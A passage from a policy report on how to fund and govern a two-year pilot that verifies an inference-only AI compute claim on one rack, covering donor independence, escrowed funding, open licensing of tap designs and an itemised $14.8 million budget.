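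If OpenAI pulled out, the project would lose a fifth of its money, but most of the research could continue. Pooling money does not help, however, if the donors share an interest. A verification fund supported mainly by AI companies would still tend to favour claims that are cheap and easy to verify. The fund could limit AI companies to, say, a quarter of the total and give them no say in choosing the grants.

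Donors should commit money for the whole pilot at the start and pay it into an account that they don't control. Nguyen and colleagues recommend linking AI companies' multi-year funding with access to their models, so that a company can't quietly withdraw either one. The account's trustee should release money when the team finishes a stage of work, such as installing the rack or publishing a report, whether or not the taps pass their test. Otherwise, the engineers would lose money by reporting a failure.

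Publication rights have to cover the designs as well as the results. Under Kraprayoon's proposed consortium agreement, companies would keep the commercial rights to what they developed, and the US government could use it freely for its own purposes. That may suit a project to protect American data centres, but it would not let Chinese engineers build their own taps. Funders should require an open licence before they pay for any design work.

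Nguyen and colleagues also propose that companies be allowed to pay for shared test equipment, but that only neutral funders pay for deciding what counts as "safe" and "tested". Their proposal is for an American regulator that would test AI models. In a verification pilot, the equivalent of those definitions is the test plan, including the exact claim and the number of mismatches that counts as a failure.

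Their rule for equipment should be stricter for verification pilots, though. An evaluator uses equipment only to test the model, whereas a verification pilot tests the tap itself, and a company that paid for the tap could influence its design. Companies can safely pay for the rack and other ordinary equipment, but someone else should pay for the taps and sensors.

American law has a similar rule for prizes. Private donors may contribute to a federal agency's competition, but the agency head may not give them special consideration in return. The organisers of a verification prize should go further and bar donors from the panel that judges it.

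### A budget for one rack

The budget below is for a two-year pilot that tests an inference-only claim on one rack. The pilot follows Cankaya in re-running samples on more than one kind of trusted hardware. Only the rack price and the rough server price come from published sources. The other figures are assumptions meant to show how the costs compare.

| Item | Cost | Basis | Who could pay |
|---|---|---|---|
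| Rack under test | $3.0M | Institute for Progress: can exceed $3M | AI developer or cloud company, as an outright gift |
| Two checking servers | $0.8M | Assumed $400,000 each; the Institute for Progress says one can cost hundreds of thousands | Each government buys its own |
| Taps, sensors, seals and spares | $0.5M | Assumed | Science funder or philanthropist |
| Premises, electricity and guards | $1.0M | Assumed | Host state |
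| Eight engineers for two years | $4.0M | Assumed $250,000 each a year | Science funder, philanthropist, or DARPA if the designs are public |
| Six red-team members for one year | $1.8M | Assumed $300,000 each | Pooled fund |
| Three staff for the test plan and reports, for two years | $1.2M | Assumed $200,000 each a year | Host state, or a foundation without AI shares |
| Reserve of 20% | $2.5M | Assumed | Pooled fund |
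| **Total** | **$14.8M** | | |

Electricity would account for about $350,000 of the $1 million for premises, if the rack drew 130 kilowatts around the clock at 15 cents a kilowatt-hour. The total excludes the cost of the attacks each government would carry out privately on its own copies of the taps.

The total is close to Milton's £10 million, or about $13 million, but so many of the figures are assumptions that the match shouldn't count as confirmation. Salaries make up more than half the cost before the reserve. If they were 50% higher, the total would rise to about $19 million. A free rack would save only about a fifth of the original total, so the organisers could turn one down if the donor wants a say in the test plan.

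The red team, the test plan and the reports cost $3 million in total, and they are the parts of the budget that most need independent money. A single foundation or neutral state could cover them. It should commit the money before anyone accepts a rack, because organisers who have the hardware but no money to test it will find it hard to refuse a donor's conditions.

A matching trial in China would need its own rack, premises, engineers and red team, though it could share the test plan. At the same prices, the two trials together would cost about $28 million, still less than RAND's lowest estimate for a secure data centre.
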